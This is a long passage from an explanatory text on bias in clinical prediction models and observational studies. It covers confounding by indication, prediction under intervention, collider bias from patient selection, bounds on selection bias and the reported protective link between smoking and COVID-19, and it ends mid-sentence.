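Suppose half of 1,000 asthmatics have mild pneumonia and half have severe pneumonia. Without intensive care, 10% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe cases would die, so the average is still 20%. Doctors send 350 of the 500 mild cases and 450 of the 500 severe cases to intensive care. Of the 200 patients left, 150 have mild pneumonia and 50 have severe pneumonia, and 15 in each group die. A model fitted to these 200 patients would estimate the risk without intensive care at 15%, which is too low because three-quarters of them have mild pneumonia, compared with half of all the asthmatics.

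This is **confounding by indication**: the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, as severity does here.

Developers also make the opposite restriction. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main purpose of 11 was to inform the decision to start it. Such models contain no information about how patients fare without the machine.

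Excluding people who start treatment later also creates immortal time bias. Someone who dies in the first week has no chance to start a drug in the second. Early deaths are therefore overrepresented among people who never took the drug, which makes the risk without it look higher than it is.

### Adding treatment to the model

A developer can also keep all patients in the data and add a column for whether each one received the treatment. A doctor could then enter "yes" and "no" in turn and compare the predicted risks. In the example with mild and severe pneumonia, a model that includes asthma and intensive care but not severity would again predict a 15% risk for "no". Like the prediction from the model that excludes treated patients, this estimate comes from patients whom doctors chose to leave untreated.

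Van Geloven and colleagues took a model from PREDICT, a study of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes drugs for high blood pressure. The model predicted an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. When they changed only the entry for the drugs to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. It would be a mistake to advise her to stop taking the drugs because of this result. The predicted risk was probably higher with the drugs because people taking them had a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease and which the model did not include.

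Adjusting for more confounders can reverse such a result. In *Bayesian additive regression trees for evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data*, Xia, Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2026) studied azithromycin, an antibiotic that helps prevent flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Among 260,023 British patients, 440 started the drug soon after a first flare-up. Of these, 15.9% had another flare-up or died during the next two months of follow-up, compared with 13.8% of the others. The drug still looked harmful after adjustment for the features an existing risk calculator uses, such as age, smoking and lung function.

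After the researchers adjusted for 14 more variables, including other lung diseases, azithromycin appeared to lower the risk by about one percentage point on average. One of these variables was bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways, which affected 10.2% of the patients who took azithromycin and 1.3% of the rest. An earlier trial had also found that the drug reduces flare-ups, so the adjusted result is more believable than the crude one. But the expected benefit calculated from that trial was 3.5 percentage points, and some confounding may remain.

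Adding treatment to a model can therefore work, but only under demanding conditions. According to van Geloven and colleagues, the other predictors must meet the earlier conditions for a causal comparison, and the way patients entered the data must not have created collider bias. Developers usually choose predictors for accuracy, without considering these requirements.

### Estimating risk under a chosen treatment

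The remaining option is to estimate what would happen if everyone received a particular treatment, or if nobody did. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends using data from randomised trials where possible, because random assignment prevents confounding by indication. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see, so developers often use ordinary medical records instead.

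Boyer and colleagues describe two ways to do this, and both recover the correct answer for the 1,000 asthmatics with mild or severe pneumonia:

- **Standardisation.** The analyst estimates the death rate among untreated patients at each level of severity, which is 10% for mild cases and 30% for severe ones. Half of all the asthmatics are mild cases and half are severe, so the risk without intensive care is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.
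- **Weighting.** Only 50 of the 500 severe cases went untreated, so each of them counts as 10 patients. Each of the 150 untreated mild cases counts as 3.33. The 15 deaths in each group then count as 150 and 50, or 200 deaths among 1,000 patients, which is again 20%.

If 5% of the patients in intensive care die, the developer's choices give these results for the same 1,000 asthmatics:

| How the developer handles treatment | What the result describes | Estimated risk |
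|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Asthmatics under current care | 7% |
| Excludes treated patients | Asthmatics whom doctors left untreated | 15% |
| Adds it as a predictor and enters "no" | Asthmatics whom doctors left untreated | 15% |
| Estimates risk without treatment, adjusting for severity | All asthmatics, if none received intensive care | 20% |

Boyer and colleagues point out that developers can use many variables to remove confounding during training, then produce a model that needs doctors to enter only a few of them. The finished model can therefore leave out severity.

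One of the method's three assumptions is **no unmeasured confounding**, which means that among patients who are alike on the recorded variables, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. No one can prove this from the records, although they sometimes contain warning signs.

In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) studied 710 men in Turin with prostate cancer that had not spread. Surgeons had removed the prostate in 302 of them within six months. The researchers fitted equations for how outcomes depended on surgery and other features, then simulated a group in which nobody had the operation. A model fitted to this simulated group had an AUC of 0.84, and one that ignored treatment had an AUC of 0.83. For 11.6% of the men, the two models placed the predicted risk of the cancer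 spreading in different risk bands, each at least five percentage points wide.

Surgery appeared to reduce deaths from causes other than prostate cancer by about 60% (hazard ratio 0.39, interval 0.20 to 0.75). Removing the prostate is unlikely to prevent heart attacks or strokes, so surgeons probably operated on men who were healthier in ways the records did not capture. Zugna and colleagues acknowledge this. Their simulated group therefore probably has too many deaths from other causes.

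The method also needs a **well-defined treatment**. In the Turin study, "no surgery" covered radiotherapy, hormone therapy and monitoring alone, so the estimated risk without surgery depends on how common each of these was in Turin at the time. "Not admitted" would be similarly vague for pneumonia, because a patient at home might have antibiotics and daily visits from a nurse, or neither.

Finally, **some patients of every type must receive the treatment and some must not**, a condition called positivity or overlap. The 14,199 pneumonia inpatients do not meet this condition, because none of them stayed at home. Collecting data on patients at home might not help with asthmatics. Suppose doctors admitted all but five of 500 asthmatics with severe pneumonia. Each of the five would represent 100 patients in the estimate. If mild cases were equally common, one extra death among the five would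 raise the estimated risk at home for all asthmatics by 10 percentage points. The five might also be unusual, for example because they had refused admission or had chosen to die at home.

If doctors had admitted every severe case, a computer could still estimate the risk without admission by extending the pattern from mild cases or from patients without asthma, but there would be no records to check the estimate against. The azithromycin study has a similar gap. All 440 patients who started the drug were also taking another medicine, as were half of the other patients. The records contain no comparable azithromycin patients for the half who weren't taking it.

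### Target trial emulation

Many mistakes in this kind of analysis come from vague decisions about who counts as treated and when follow-up begins. Researchers can avoid these mistakes through **target trial emulation**, in which they write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate each part of it with existing records. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) lists the parts as eligibility, treatment strategies, assignment, follow-up, outcome, comparison and analysis plan.

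For the pneumonia question, the trial might enrol adults diagnosed in an emergency department whom a doctor could reasonably either admit or send home. It would assign each patient at diagnosis to hospital or home and count deaths within 30 days, wherever they occurred. In the emulation, doctors have already made the assignment, so the analyst adjusts for what they knew when they decided. This protocol rules out some of the data used in 1997, such as the worst blood test from the first 48 hours in hospital, because a patient sent home would have no such test.

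For example, *Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes* lists each part of the protocol from an existing trial of the two drugs beside the researchers' plan for reproducing it from Chinese hospital records. The researchers checked eligibility, assigned treatment and started follow-up at the same point, known as time zero, which guards against immortal time bias.

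Boyer and colleagues used the same approach to build a prediction model for cardiovascular risk, emulating a single-group trial in which nobody starts a statin. Emulation makes the question precise and removes timing errors, but unmeasured confounding may remain because doctors still chose the treatments.

### A cardiovascular model for several treatments

Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, take drug effects from published research, mainly reviews of trials, instead of estimating them from medical records. They build these effects into models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which they fitted and tested on the records of four million people in the UK.

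The researchers illustrate the results with Jane, an invented 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model with blood pressure drugs as a predictor gives her a risk of 17.68% with the drugs and 15.32% without them, the same reversal as in PREDICT. When they fix the drugs' effect at the value from trials, her risk is 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without them.

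This model predicts the wrong risks at Jane's next visit if she has taken the drugs and her blood pressure has fallen to 120. Her predicted risk is now 11.05% with the drugs and 14.96% without, although nothing else about her has changed. The model counts the drugs' benefit twice, once through the entry for the drugs and once through the lower blood pressure, which is a mediator of their effect. Sperrin and colleagues correct this by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment, which keeps her predicted risks at 13.01% with the drugs and 17.54% without at both visits.

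Their most flexible version uses an ordinary prediction model for the first visit and adds the effects of later changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. It estimates Jane's risk at 16.88% if she changes nothing, 12.64% with statins, and 10.74% if drugs lower her blood pressure to 120. On average, its predicted risks were within about 0.1 percentage points of the outcomes used to test it.

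That result is less reassuring than it seems, because it is hard to test predictions of outcomes under treatment that patients did not receive. In the pneumonia example, a model that correctly gave asthmatics a 20% risk of death without intensive care would look badly calibrated on records in which 7% of them died. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) reports this problem in real data, where the standard evaluation made a model of risk without treatment look poorly calibrated, although the model did better than an ordinary one on a related task.

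Sperrin and colleagues therefore adjusted the recorded outcomes to what they would have been under the treatment plan, using the same drug effects they had built into the models. This checks the rest of the model but not the drug effects. They also tried a method that does not assume those effects, which drops patients from the test once they depart from the treatment plan and gives more weight to similar patients who keep to it. With this method, the flexible model looked miscalibrated, and a small fraction of the patients received most of the weight. When the researchers used the method to estimate the drug effects, the estimates were in the wrong direction, which suggests that confounding by indication remained even in four million records.

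## How selecting patients creates false associations

The pneumonia project's main dataset included only patients whom doctors had decided to admit. Selecting patients this way can create an association between two unrelated things. The classic example dates from the 1940s, when some doctors removed the gall bladder to treat diabetes because they believed that diabetes and gall bladder disease were related. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, showed that hospital records could make the two diseases look related even if they were not.

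Downey works through a simplified version in *Jumping to Conclusions*. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gall bladder, and neither disease affects the other. The chance of being in hospital is 5% for people with only one of the diseases, 9.75% for people with both, and 1% for everyone else. Of the 514 hospital patients with diabetes, 29 (5.7%) have gall bladder disease, compared with 1,485 (13.4%) of the 11,088 without diabetes. The odds ratio is 0.39 among hospital patients, although it is 1 in the whole population. The difference arises because a hospital patient without diabetes must be there for some other reason, and gall bladder disease is one of the more likely reasons.

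By the 1950s, the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer also came largely from hospital patients. Kraus (1954), in *The Use of Hospital Data…*, argued that Berkson's problem did not affect this evidence, because smoking, unlike gall bladder disease, does not by itself send anyone to hospital. But Kraus noted that the problem could arise if smoking caused some of the diseases in the comparison group. If 1.4% of smokers without lung cancer, but only 0.5% of non-smokers, were in hospital with diseases in that group, about 81% of the comparison patients would smoke, compared with 60% of the population, which could hide a real link with lung cancer.

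This error can make smoking look protective when it isn't, although Kraus found it reassuring because it could hide a real harm but not create a false one. For a disease that smoking does not affect, the same comparison group would give an odds ratio of 0.36.

### Conditioning on a common effect

Epidemiologists had many names for errors like these, including volunteer bias and healthy-worker bias. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) traced them to a single structure. The bias arises when an analysis conditions on a common effect of two variables, meaning that it restricts the data by that effect or adjusts for it. One of the variables is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. The paper calls this selection bias, but **collider bias** is the more specific name.

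The words "or a cause of" matter, because the exposure and the outcome need not affect selection directly. One explanation for the asthma rule was that doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia:

asthma → admission ← severe pneumonia → death

Death comes after admission, so it cannot affect who is admitted, but severity affects both admission and death. In the earlier example, 70% of the admitted asthmatics had mild pneumonia, compared with 30% of the other admitted patients. Those shares would result if 90% of pneumonia cases were mild both in people with asthma and in people without it, and doctors admitted every severe case, 26% of the mild cases with asthma and 4.8% of the mild cases without it.

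In a longer version, neither the exposure nor the outcome affects selection, but a cause of each one does. Hernán and colleagues give the example of people who volunteer for a study of smoking and heart disease:

smoking ← lifestyle → volunteering ← family history → heart disease

Suppose that people with healthy habits and people with a family history of heart disease both volunteer more often. A smoker who volunteers is then more likely than other volunteers to have the family history, so smoking looks more dangerous than it is. Statisticians call this **M-bias** because the diagram forms an M when the two causes are at the top. The fourth simulation by D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues had this structure, and adjusting for an early variable gave 0.88 instead of 1.

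Conditioning on a consequence of the collider has a similar effect and is easy to do by accident with medical records. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) imagine students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which the example assumes are unrelated. Students who read 10,000 randomly chosen charts find a risk ratio of 1.0. Those who use only the 1,427 patients seen at the rheumatology clinic find 0.11, as if gout prevented arthritis. A third group might not use the clinic's list but require a joint fluid test to confirm each case of gout. Because rheumatologists perform most of these tests, that group would still end up with mostly the clinic's patients.

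Selection can also create false associations in randomised trials. Volunteering cannot bias the comparison if random assignment comes afterwards, but patients who drop out later can still bias it. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of an HIV drug in which some patients leave because of side effects and others leave because their immune systems are failing. The treated patients who stay tend to have stronger immune systems than the untreated patients who stay, so the drug appears to prevent AIDS even if it has no effect.

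### Confounding and unrepresentative samples

Confounding does not depend on how a sample is chosen. People who carry matches get lung cancer more often because they are more likely to smoke, and a register of the entire population would show the same association. Collider bias from selection would disappear in that register because it comes from leaving people out. A larger sample chosen in the same way would fix neither problem.

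A sample can also be unrepresentative without collider bias. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points in people under 65 and by 10 points in older people. In a trial where 80% of the volunteers are under 65, the average benefit is 3.6 points. In a population split evenly between the two age groups, it would be 6 points. The trial's result is too low for the population but correct for the people who took part, and anyone who knows the population's ages can use the benefit in each age group to calculate the population's average.

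Collider bias is worse because, as Griffith and colleagues explain, the estimated effect is wrong even for the people in the sample. For example, gout does not protect the rheumatology clinic's patients from arthritis. Weiskopf and colleagues conclude that doctors should not test patients with and without gout differently. That seems too strong for doctors at the clinic. Patients there who have gout are less likely to have arthritis as well, because the gout already explains their visit. This association could help the clinic decide whom to test first, even though it doesn't show how gout affects the risk of arthritis.

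### The arithmetic of selection

For an exposure and a disease that a person either has or does not have, one formula gives the size of the bias. Let p₁₁ be the chance of selection for someone with both, p₁₀ with the exposure only, p₀₁ with the disease only, and p₀₀ with neither. Selection multiplies the number of people in each group by that group's chance, so:

OR in the sample = OR in the population × (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

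In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 25% smoke and 10% have an infection, and smoking and infection are unrelated. Smoking raises the chance of being tested by 10 percentage points, perhaps because smokers cough more, and infection raises it by 40.

| Group | People | Chance of a test | Expected number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected smokers | 250 | 55% | 137.5 |
| Uninfected smokers | 2,250 | 15% | 337.5 |
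| Infected non-smokers | 750 | 45% | 337.5 |
| Uninfected non-smokers | 6,750 | 5% | 337.5 |

Among people who are tested, 29% of smokers and 50% of non-smokers are infected, which gives an odds ratio of (0.55 × 0.05) / (0.15 × 0.45) = 0.41. If smoking doubled the odds of infection and the chances of being tested stayed the same, the odds ratio among those tested would be 0.81, so smoking would still look mildly protective.

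If selection depends only on the exposure or only on the disease, the four chances cancel and the odds ratio is correct. Researchers can therefore run case-control studies, which deliberately include a much larger share of people with a disease than of people without it.

The chances of being tested can also cancel out in the odds ratio when both smoking and infection affect them. Suppose 2% of uninfected non-smokers have a test, as do 6% of uninfected smokers, 18% of infected non-smokers and 54% of infected smokers. Each group then contributes 135 people. Half of those tested smoke and half are infected, which is very different from the population, but the odds ratio is exactly 1. Here smoking multiplies the chance of a test by three and infection by nine, and someone with both has 27 times the baseline chance. The odds ratio falls below 1 if the chance for someone with both is lower than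 the product of the two effects, and rises above 1 if it is higher. If every infected smoker in this example had a test, the odds ratio would be 1.85.

Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, express this with a model of selection:

log P(selected) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

Here X is the exposure and Y the disease, each coded 1 or 0. Substituting the four combinations of X and Y into the odds ratio formula cancels every term except δ₃, including δ₁ and δ₂, the separate effects of smoking and infection on testing. Selection therefore multiplies the odds ratio by e to the power δ₃. In the first example, δ₃ is −0.90.

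Sterne (2020) gives a rule of thumb for the direction of the bias in *We should be cautious about associations of patient characteristics with COVID-19 outcomes*. The bias is usually towards a negative association if both factors make selection more likely or both make it less likely, and towards a positive one if they work in opposite directions. For example, suppose smoking lowers the chance of a test by 10 percentage points, from 15% to 5% without infection and from 55% to 45% with it. The odds ratio is then 2.45 instead of 0.41. The multiplying example is an exception to the rule. *Beyond Berkson* (2025) describes another, in which adding a third disease to Berkson's hospital can turn the negative correlation positive. That cannot happen if the third disease is independent of the first, of the second, and of having at least one of them.

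Stricter selection tends to distort associations more. Downey used the college admission test results of about 1,400 Americans, whose verbal and mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.69 among those with a combined score of at least 700, close to zero among those with at least 1,200, and −0.34 among those with at least 1,320, the cut-off for an imaginary elite university.

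### COVID-19 tests and symptom apps

Early in the pandemic, countries rationed scarce tests. Griffith and colleagues describe a simplified version of the British rules before late April 2020, in which only front-line health workers and members of the public ill enough for hospital could get a test. They suppose that exposure to more virus makes health workers more severely ill than other people.

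Suppose 20% of 1,000 infected health workers become severely ill, compared with 10% of 10,000 other infected people. If all the health workers are tested, but only the 1,000 severe cases among the others are, the test data will show severe illness in 20% of infected health workers and 100% of other infected people. Working in a hospital will appear to protect people from severe illness, although in this example it doubles the risk.

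Fenton (2020), in *A note on 'Collider bias undermines our understanding…'*, extends the example to anything common among health workers, such as stress. Fenton argues that researchers studying test data would probably conclude that stress reduces the risk of COVID-19, and that even close contact with infected people would appear to reduce it.

To see how selective testing was in practice, Griffith and colleagues used UK Biobank, a research project that holds volunteers' health data. By April 2020, COVID-19 test data were available for 1,410 of its 486,967 participants. Of the 2,556 traits the researchers checked, 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, using a threshold chosen so that only about 5% of the flagged associations should be due to chance. These traits included frailty, medications, air pollution, income and diet. One of the strongest associations was with a genetic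 marker of ancestry, which the researchers warn could distort comparisons of infection between ethnic groups.

Some of the 811 traits linked to testing may still have correct associations with infection. A trait might be linked to testing only because it makes infection more likely, and infected people seek tests. Selection would then depend on infection alone, which leaves the odds ratio correct. For the other traits, the size of the bias depends on how the trait and infection combine to affect testing, and no one can work that out without knowing who was infected among the 485,557 people without a test. The analysis does show that the people tested were not a random subset of the participants.

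Griffith and colleagues also describe how the association between ACE inhibitors, which are common drugs for high blood pressure, and COVID-19 changed with the sample. Some doctors feared that the drugs made people more susceptible to COVID-19, so researchers studied data from a British app through which people reported their symptoms, medicines and test results. In an early version of the data, the odds ratio for COVID-19 among people taking the drugs was above 4. In a later, larger version, people taking the drugs were about twice as likely to report COVID-19 based on symptoms, after adjustment for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. Among app users who had taken a test, the drugs looked slightly protective, but the evidence was too weak to show any association.

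Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation. People who take these drugs may follow their health closely and be keen to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to report. But if taking the drugs and having symptoms each simply add to the chance of taking part, the bias makes the drugs look protective. A falsely high odds ratio could arise if the two strongly reinforced each other, for example if worried patients hurried to the app once they felt ill, or if one of them reduced participation.

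The outcome also changed between the analyses, from reported symptoms to a test result. ACE inhibitors often cause a dry cough, which could be mistaken for a symptom of COVID-19. Selection is therefore a plausible explanation but not the only one. The app's researchers found that non-random participation could explain the whole association. Medical guidelines continued to recommend the drugs.

### When selection helps a forecast

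The invented smoking example also illustrates Griffith and colleagues' point that a model trained on tested Londoners may work well on people tested in the north-east of England. Among people who are tested, a model based only on smoking status would correctly give smokers a 29% risk of infection and non-smokers a 50% risk, with an AUC of 0.61. It would perform equally well in another city with the same testing habits.

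In the general population, smokers and non-smokers both have a 10% risk, so the model's AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Lowering all its predictions to match the population's average would not fix it, because it would still rate smokers as safer. The same failure could occur within the first city if testing rules changed. Under the rules that give chances of being tested of 2%, 6%, 18% and 54%, smoking no longer helps prediction, although the virus and the population have not changed. A hospital using such a model therefore needs to watch for changes in who gets tested, as well as changes in the disease.

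### Sampling, checking and weighting

Griffith and colleagues think collider bias is best prevented when designing a study. If researchers tested a random 1,150 of the 10,000 people, every group would have the same chance of selection and the odds ratio would be 1, apart from chance variation. The estimate would be less precise, because the sample would contain about 115 infected people, compared with 475 among the 1,150 people tested in the ordinary way. Inviting people at random also does not guarantee a random sample, because some people refuse and others drop out.

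When the data already exist, researchers can compare the sample with the population. In the first example, 41% of people who had tests smoke, compared with 25% of the population, which is a useful warning. But the comparison can mislead in both directions. In the example where the chances multiply, 50% of those tested smoke and there is no bias. And a sample can match the population on both factors and still be badly biased:

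| Group | People | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Infected smokers | 250 | 10 |
| Uninfected smokers | 2,250 | 240 |
| Infected non-smokers | 750 | 90 |
| Uninfected non-smokers | 6,750 | 660 |

In this sample, exactly 25% of people smoke and 10% are infected, but the odds ratio between smoking and infection is 0.31. This could happen if infected smokers were often too ill to take part.

Researchers can also check for selection bias with a negative control, a factor that cannot affect the disease. If that factor is associated with the disease in the sample, selection may be the reason. Another check is to look for correlations between traits that should be unrelated.

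The weighting method from the previous section, **inverse probability weighting**, can also correct for selection. Each person in the sample counts as one divided by their chance of being selected. Among the tested people in the smoking example, each uninfected non-smoker counts as 20 people, each uninfected smoker as 6.67, each infected non-smoker as 2.22 and each infected smoker as 1.82. The weighted group sizes are 6,750, 2,250, 750 and 250, the same as in the original population, so the odds ratio is 1 again.

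But to calculate those weights, an analyst must know what share of infected people were tested, and nobody knows how many untested people were infected. The analyst does know that 475 of 2,500 smokers and 675 of 7,500 non-smokers were tested. Weights based on these figures restore the correct proportion of smokers, but the odds ratio stays at 0.41. Every smoker gets one weight and every non-smoker another, so the odds of infection within each group don't change.

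Better data on people outside the sample would help. If people seek tests because of symptoms, whether or not the infection causes them, researchers could calculate suitable weights from a survey that recorded everyone's symptoms and smoking. UK Biobank has extensive data on participants who weren't tested, but Griffith and colleagues note that it doesn't record their symptoms or how readily they seek care. As with treatment, weighting fails if some group has no chance of being selected. Data that cover only hospital patients are even harder to correct, because estimating the weights requires data on people outside the sample.

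Selection does not always distort an association much. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* (2023) examined the link between smoking and having a proctoscopic examination, an inspection of the rectum. The odds ratio was 0.69 in the full data and 0.76 among people who had agreed to let researchers link their insurance records. Selection could have turned the negative association positive only if smokers' odds of taking part were no more than about 0.37 times those of non-smokers, and the gap between people who had and had not had the examination was similarly large.

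### Bounds and parameter searches

When researchers cannot calculate the weights, they can still ask how strong selection would have to be to explain a result. In *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, Smith and VanderWeele (2019) derive an upper limit on the bias from an unmeasured factor U, such as access to medical care. The limit holds only if selection is unrelated to the disease after accounting for exposure and U.

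For each exposure group, the researcher supplies two numbers. The first, r, is the largest ratio between the risks of disease at different values of U. The second, s, measures how much more common some value of U is among the selected than among the unselected, or the other way round in the unexposed group. The two combine into a factor:

B = (r × s) / (r + s − 1)

Selection can inflate the risk ratio by at most B for the exposed multiplied by B for the unexposed.

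Smith and VanderWeele apply this to a Brazilian study of Zika virus in pregnancy and microcephaly, in which a baby's head is abnormally small. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1, with an interval from 13.0 upwards. It included live births and stillbirths but missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Suppose access to care changes the risk of microcephaly by a factor of 2 in both groups, and that s is 1.7 for infected women and 1.5 for uninfected women. B is then 1.26 for infected women and 1.20 for uninfected women, so selection could have inflated the odds ratio by a factor of at most 1.26 × 1.20, or 1.51. Dividing 73.1 by 1.51 still leaves an odds ratio of 48.4.

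They also give a shortcut for researchers who cannot estimate r and s. If all four numbers are equal, each must be at least √RR + √(RR − √RR) to explain away an observed risk ratio RR. This threshold is 16.6 for the Zika result and 6.7 for the lower end of its interval. Few behavioural or social differences are that strong. In the smoking example, infection is 1.73 times as common among tested non-smokers as among tested smokers, so the threshold is only about 2. Moderate selection can easily produce that association.

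The method can also show that an attempt to avoid one bias has created another. In the 1970s, researchers worried that doctors found more endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining) in women taking oestrogen because they examined those women more closely. So they restricted a study to women who had had a diagnostic procedure on the womb, and the odds ratio for oestrogen fell from 11.98 to 2.30. But both oestrogen and cancer can cause symptoms that lead to the procedure, which makes it a collider. Smith and VanderWeele calculate that selection could explain the whole drop only if, among women not taking oestrogen, cancer was more than 5.2 times as common in those who had the procedure as in those who had not. This is quite plausible, because doctors reserve such procedures mainly for women with symptoms.

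A bound is a worst case, so the actual bias may be much smaller. The calculation assumes that researchers have dealt with confounding and measurement error.

A **parameter search** uses the selection chances directly. The researcher tries many combinations and records the odds ratio that each would produce if the exposure had no effect. Griffith and colleagues built a web tool for this and used it on a French study of smoking and COVID-19, which the next section discusses. A small search for the invented example might keep the chance of a test at 5% for uninfected non-smokers and 15% for uninfected smokers, and vary the other two:

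| Chance for infected non-smokers | OR if infected smokers have the same chance | OR if their chance is 10 points higher | OR if their chance is three times as high, up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 45% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Some bias is unavoidable when infected non-smokers have a 45% chance of being tested, because infected smokers would need an impossible 135% chance to bring the odds ratio back to 1. Partial knowledge of how testing works can therefore be enough to determine the direction of the bias, even if its exact size remains unknown. But some combinations are far more realistic than others, so the share that produce a false association is not the probability that a published result is false. A simple search also leaves out other influences on selection, and many weak influences can together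 have a strong effect.

*Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* (Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2025) narrows Smith and VanderWeele's bounds by using the share of each exposure group that entered the study. The risk among people in the study is known, so only the risk among the others is uncertain. If half the population is in the study, the worst case applies only to the other half.

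They use the example of whether eating breakfast affects the risk of being overweight, with data on 576 American men in their thirties from a national health survey. An analyst might include only the 436 who were married or living with a partner, hoping to remove differences in lifestyle. But marital status could be a collider in an M-shaped diagram, with education as one of its causes. Among the 436 men, 79% of those who ate breakfast and 82% of those who skipped it were overweight, a risk ratio of 0.97. The selection kept 78% of all the breakfast eaters and 63% of the skippers.

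Suppose education changes the risk of being overweight by a factor of 2 and differs between selected and unselected men by a factor of 1.5, so that every B is 1.2. The earlier method then places the true risk ratio for all 576 men between 0.67 and 1.39. The new formulas give 0.87 to 1.08, so breakfast would have at most a modest effect in either direction. Even with no assumption about how strong education's influence is, the new formulas limit the risk ratio to between 0.70 and 1.62. These ranges do not include sampling error, which is considerable because only 103 men skipped breakfast.

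The improvement depends on the study including a large part of the population. In UK Biobank, only 0.3% of participants had test data in April 2020, so the new bounds would be almost as wide as the old ones. Zetterstrom and colleagues add that when many factors affect selection, r and s can become so large that the bounds give no useful information.

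## Smoking and COVID-19: the reported protection and its explanations

Griffith and colleagues tried out their parameter search on a French study from the Pitié-Salpêtrière, a university hospital in Paris. In early 2020, doctors there asked patients with symptoms and a positive COVID-19 test whether they smoked. In *Lower Rate of Daily Smokers With Symptomatic COVID-19*, Miyara, Tubach and colleagues (2022) report that 14 of the 340 inpatients and 8 of the 139 outpatients smoked daily, or 4.1% and 6.1% of those whose smoking status was known. In 2019, 24.0% of adults in France smoked daily.

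Age explains part of the gap, because half of the ward patients were over 66 and older people smoke less. To adjust for age and sex, the researchers used a national survey of 10,352 people to estimate how many daily smokers to expect in a group of the same ages and sexes, then divided the observed number by the expected number. This standardised ratio was 0.24 for both groups, with intervals of 0.14 to 0.40 for the wards and 0.12 to 0.48 for the outpatients. The wards had 14 daily smokers, compared with about 58 expected from national rates.

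Early reports from other countries were similar. *Cytokine Release Syndrome (CRS) and Nicotine in COVID-19 Patients* combined five studies of Chinese hospital patients and counted 159 smokers, compared with 526 expected from national smoking rates. Smoking raises the risk of most respiratory infections, so researchers called the pattern the "smoker's paradox".

### The nicotine hypothesis

Miyara and colleagues suggest that nicotine, rather than smoke as a whole, may affect COVID-19. The virus enters cells by attaching to a protein called ACE2, and nicotine may change how much ACE2 the cells carry. Nicotine also acts on receptors that help limit inflammation, and excessive inflammation causes much of the damage in severe COVID-19. They add that smokers usually have to stop when they enter hospital, and that sudden withdrawal might make their illness worse. This addition makes the hypothesis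 hard to refute with hospital data, because it can explain both why patients include fewer smokers than expected and why the smokers who are admitted do poorly.

Laboratory results on smoking and nicotine conflict. Gao, Aveyard and colleagues (2022), in *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19*, cite one study in which nicotine reduced ACE2 and others that found the opposite. *The controversial effect of smoking and nicotine in SARS-CoV-2 infection* describes an analysis of gene activity in which smoking and vaping increased inflammatory signals.

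The idea that smoking might protect against COVID-19 spread quickly. *Activation of the Cholinergic Anti-Inflammatory Pathway as a Novel Therapeutic Strategy* reports that French researchers planned to test whether nicotine patches could prevent COVID-19 or make it milder, and that the World Health Organization urged scientists and the media not to amplify unproven claims. Berlin and Thomas (2020) warned in *Does Smoking Protect against Being Hospitalized for COVID-19?* that smokers might keep smoking, or former smokers relapse, to protect themselves. Miyara and colleagues stressed that smoking kills more than 78,000 people a year in France and that nobody should base medical practice on their findings.

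The tobacco industry had an interest in such results. Reddy, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of smoking on coronavirus disease 19 severity*, write that industry-funded researchers circulated an early meta-analysis concluding that smoking was not associated with severe COVID-19. Other scientists later found errors in its data and statistics. That meta-analysis was about severity and came from a different group than Miyara and colleagues, who declared no commercial or financial conflicts.

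### Patients compared with whom?

The smoking example in the previous section compared infected and uninfected people who had all been tested. *Potential Bias in Assessing the Tobacco/Nicotine—COVID-19 Association* (Berlin, 2022) explains why coughing could create a false association in such data. Smokers often cough, so many uninfected smokers seek a test. A cough in a non-smoker is more likely to be a sign of COVID-19. Tested smokers will therefore have a higher share of negative results than tested non-smokers.

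This could account for the results of a British study of 3,802 general practice patients, which Miyara and colleagues cite as support. In that study, 11.4% of smokers and 17.9% of non-smokers tested positive, an odds ratio of 0.59. Suppose smoking has no effect on infection and infected people are equally likely to take a test whether or not they smoke. Uninfected smokers would then only need to take tests 1.7 times as often as uninfected non-smokers to produce this odds ratio.

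The Paris study had no uninfected patients. Its comparison group came from a national survey that chose people at random, so smokers and non-smokers had the same chance of an invitation. Selection could therefore distort the result mainly through the patients, and the size of the distortion depends on one ratio:

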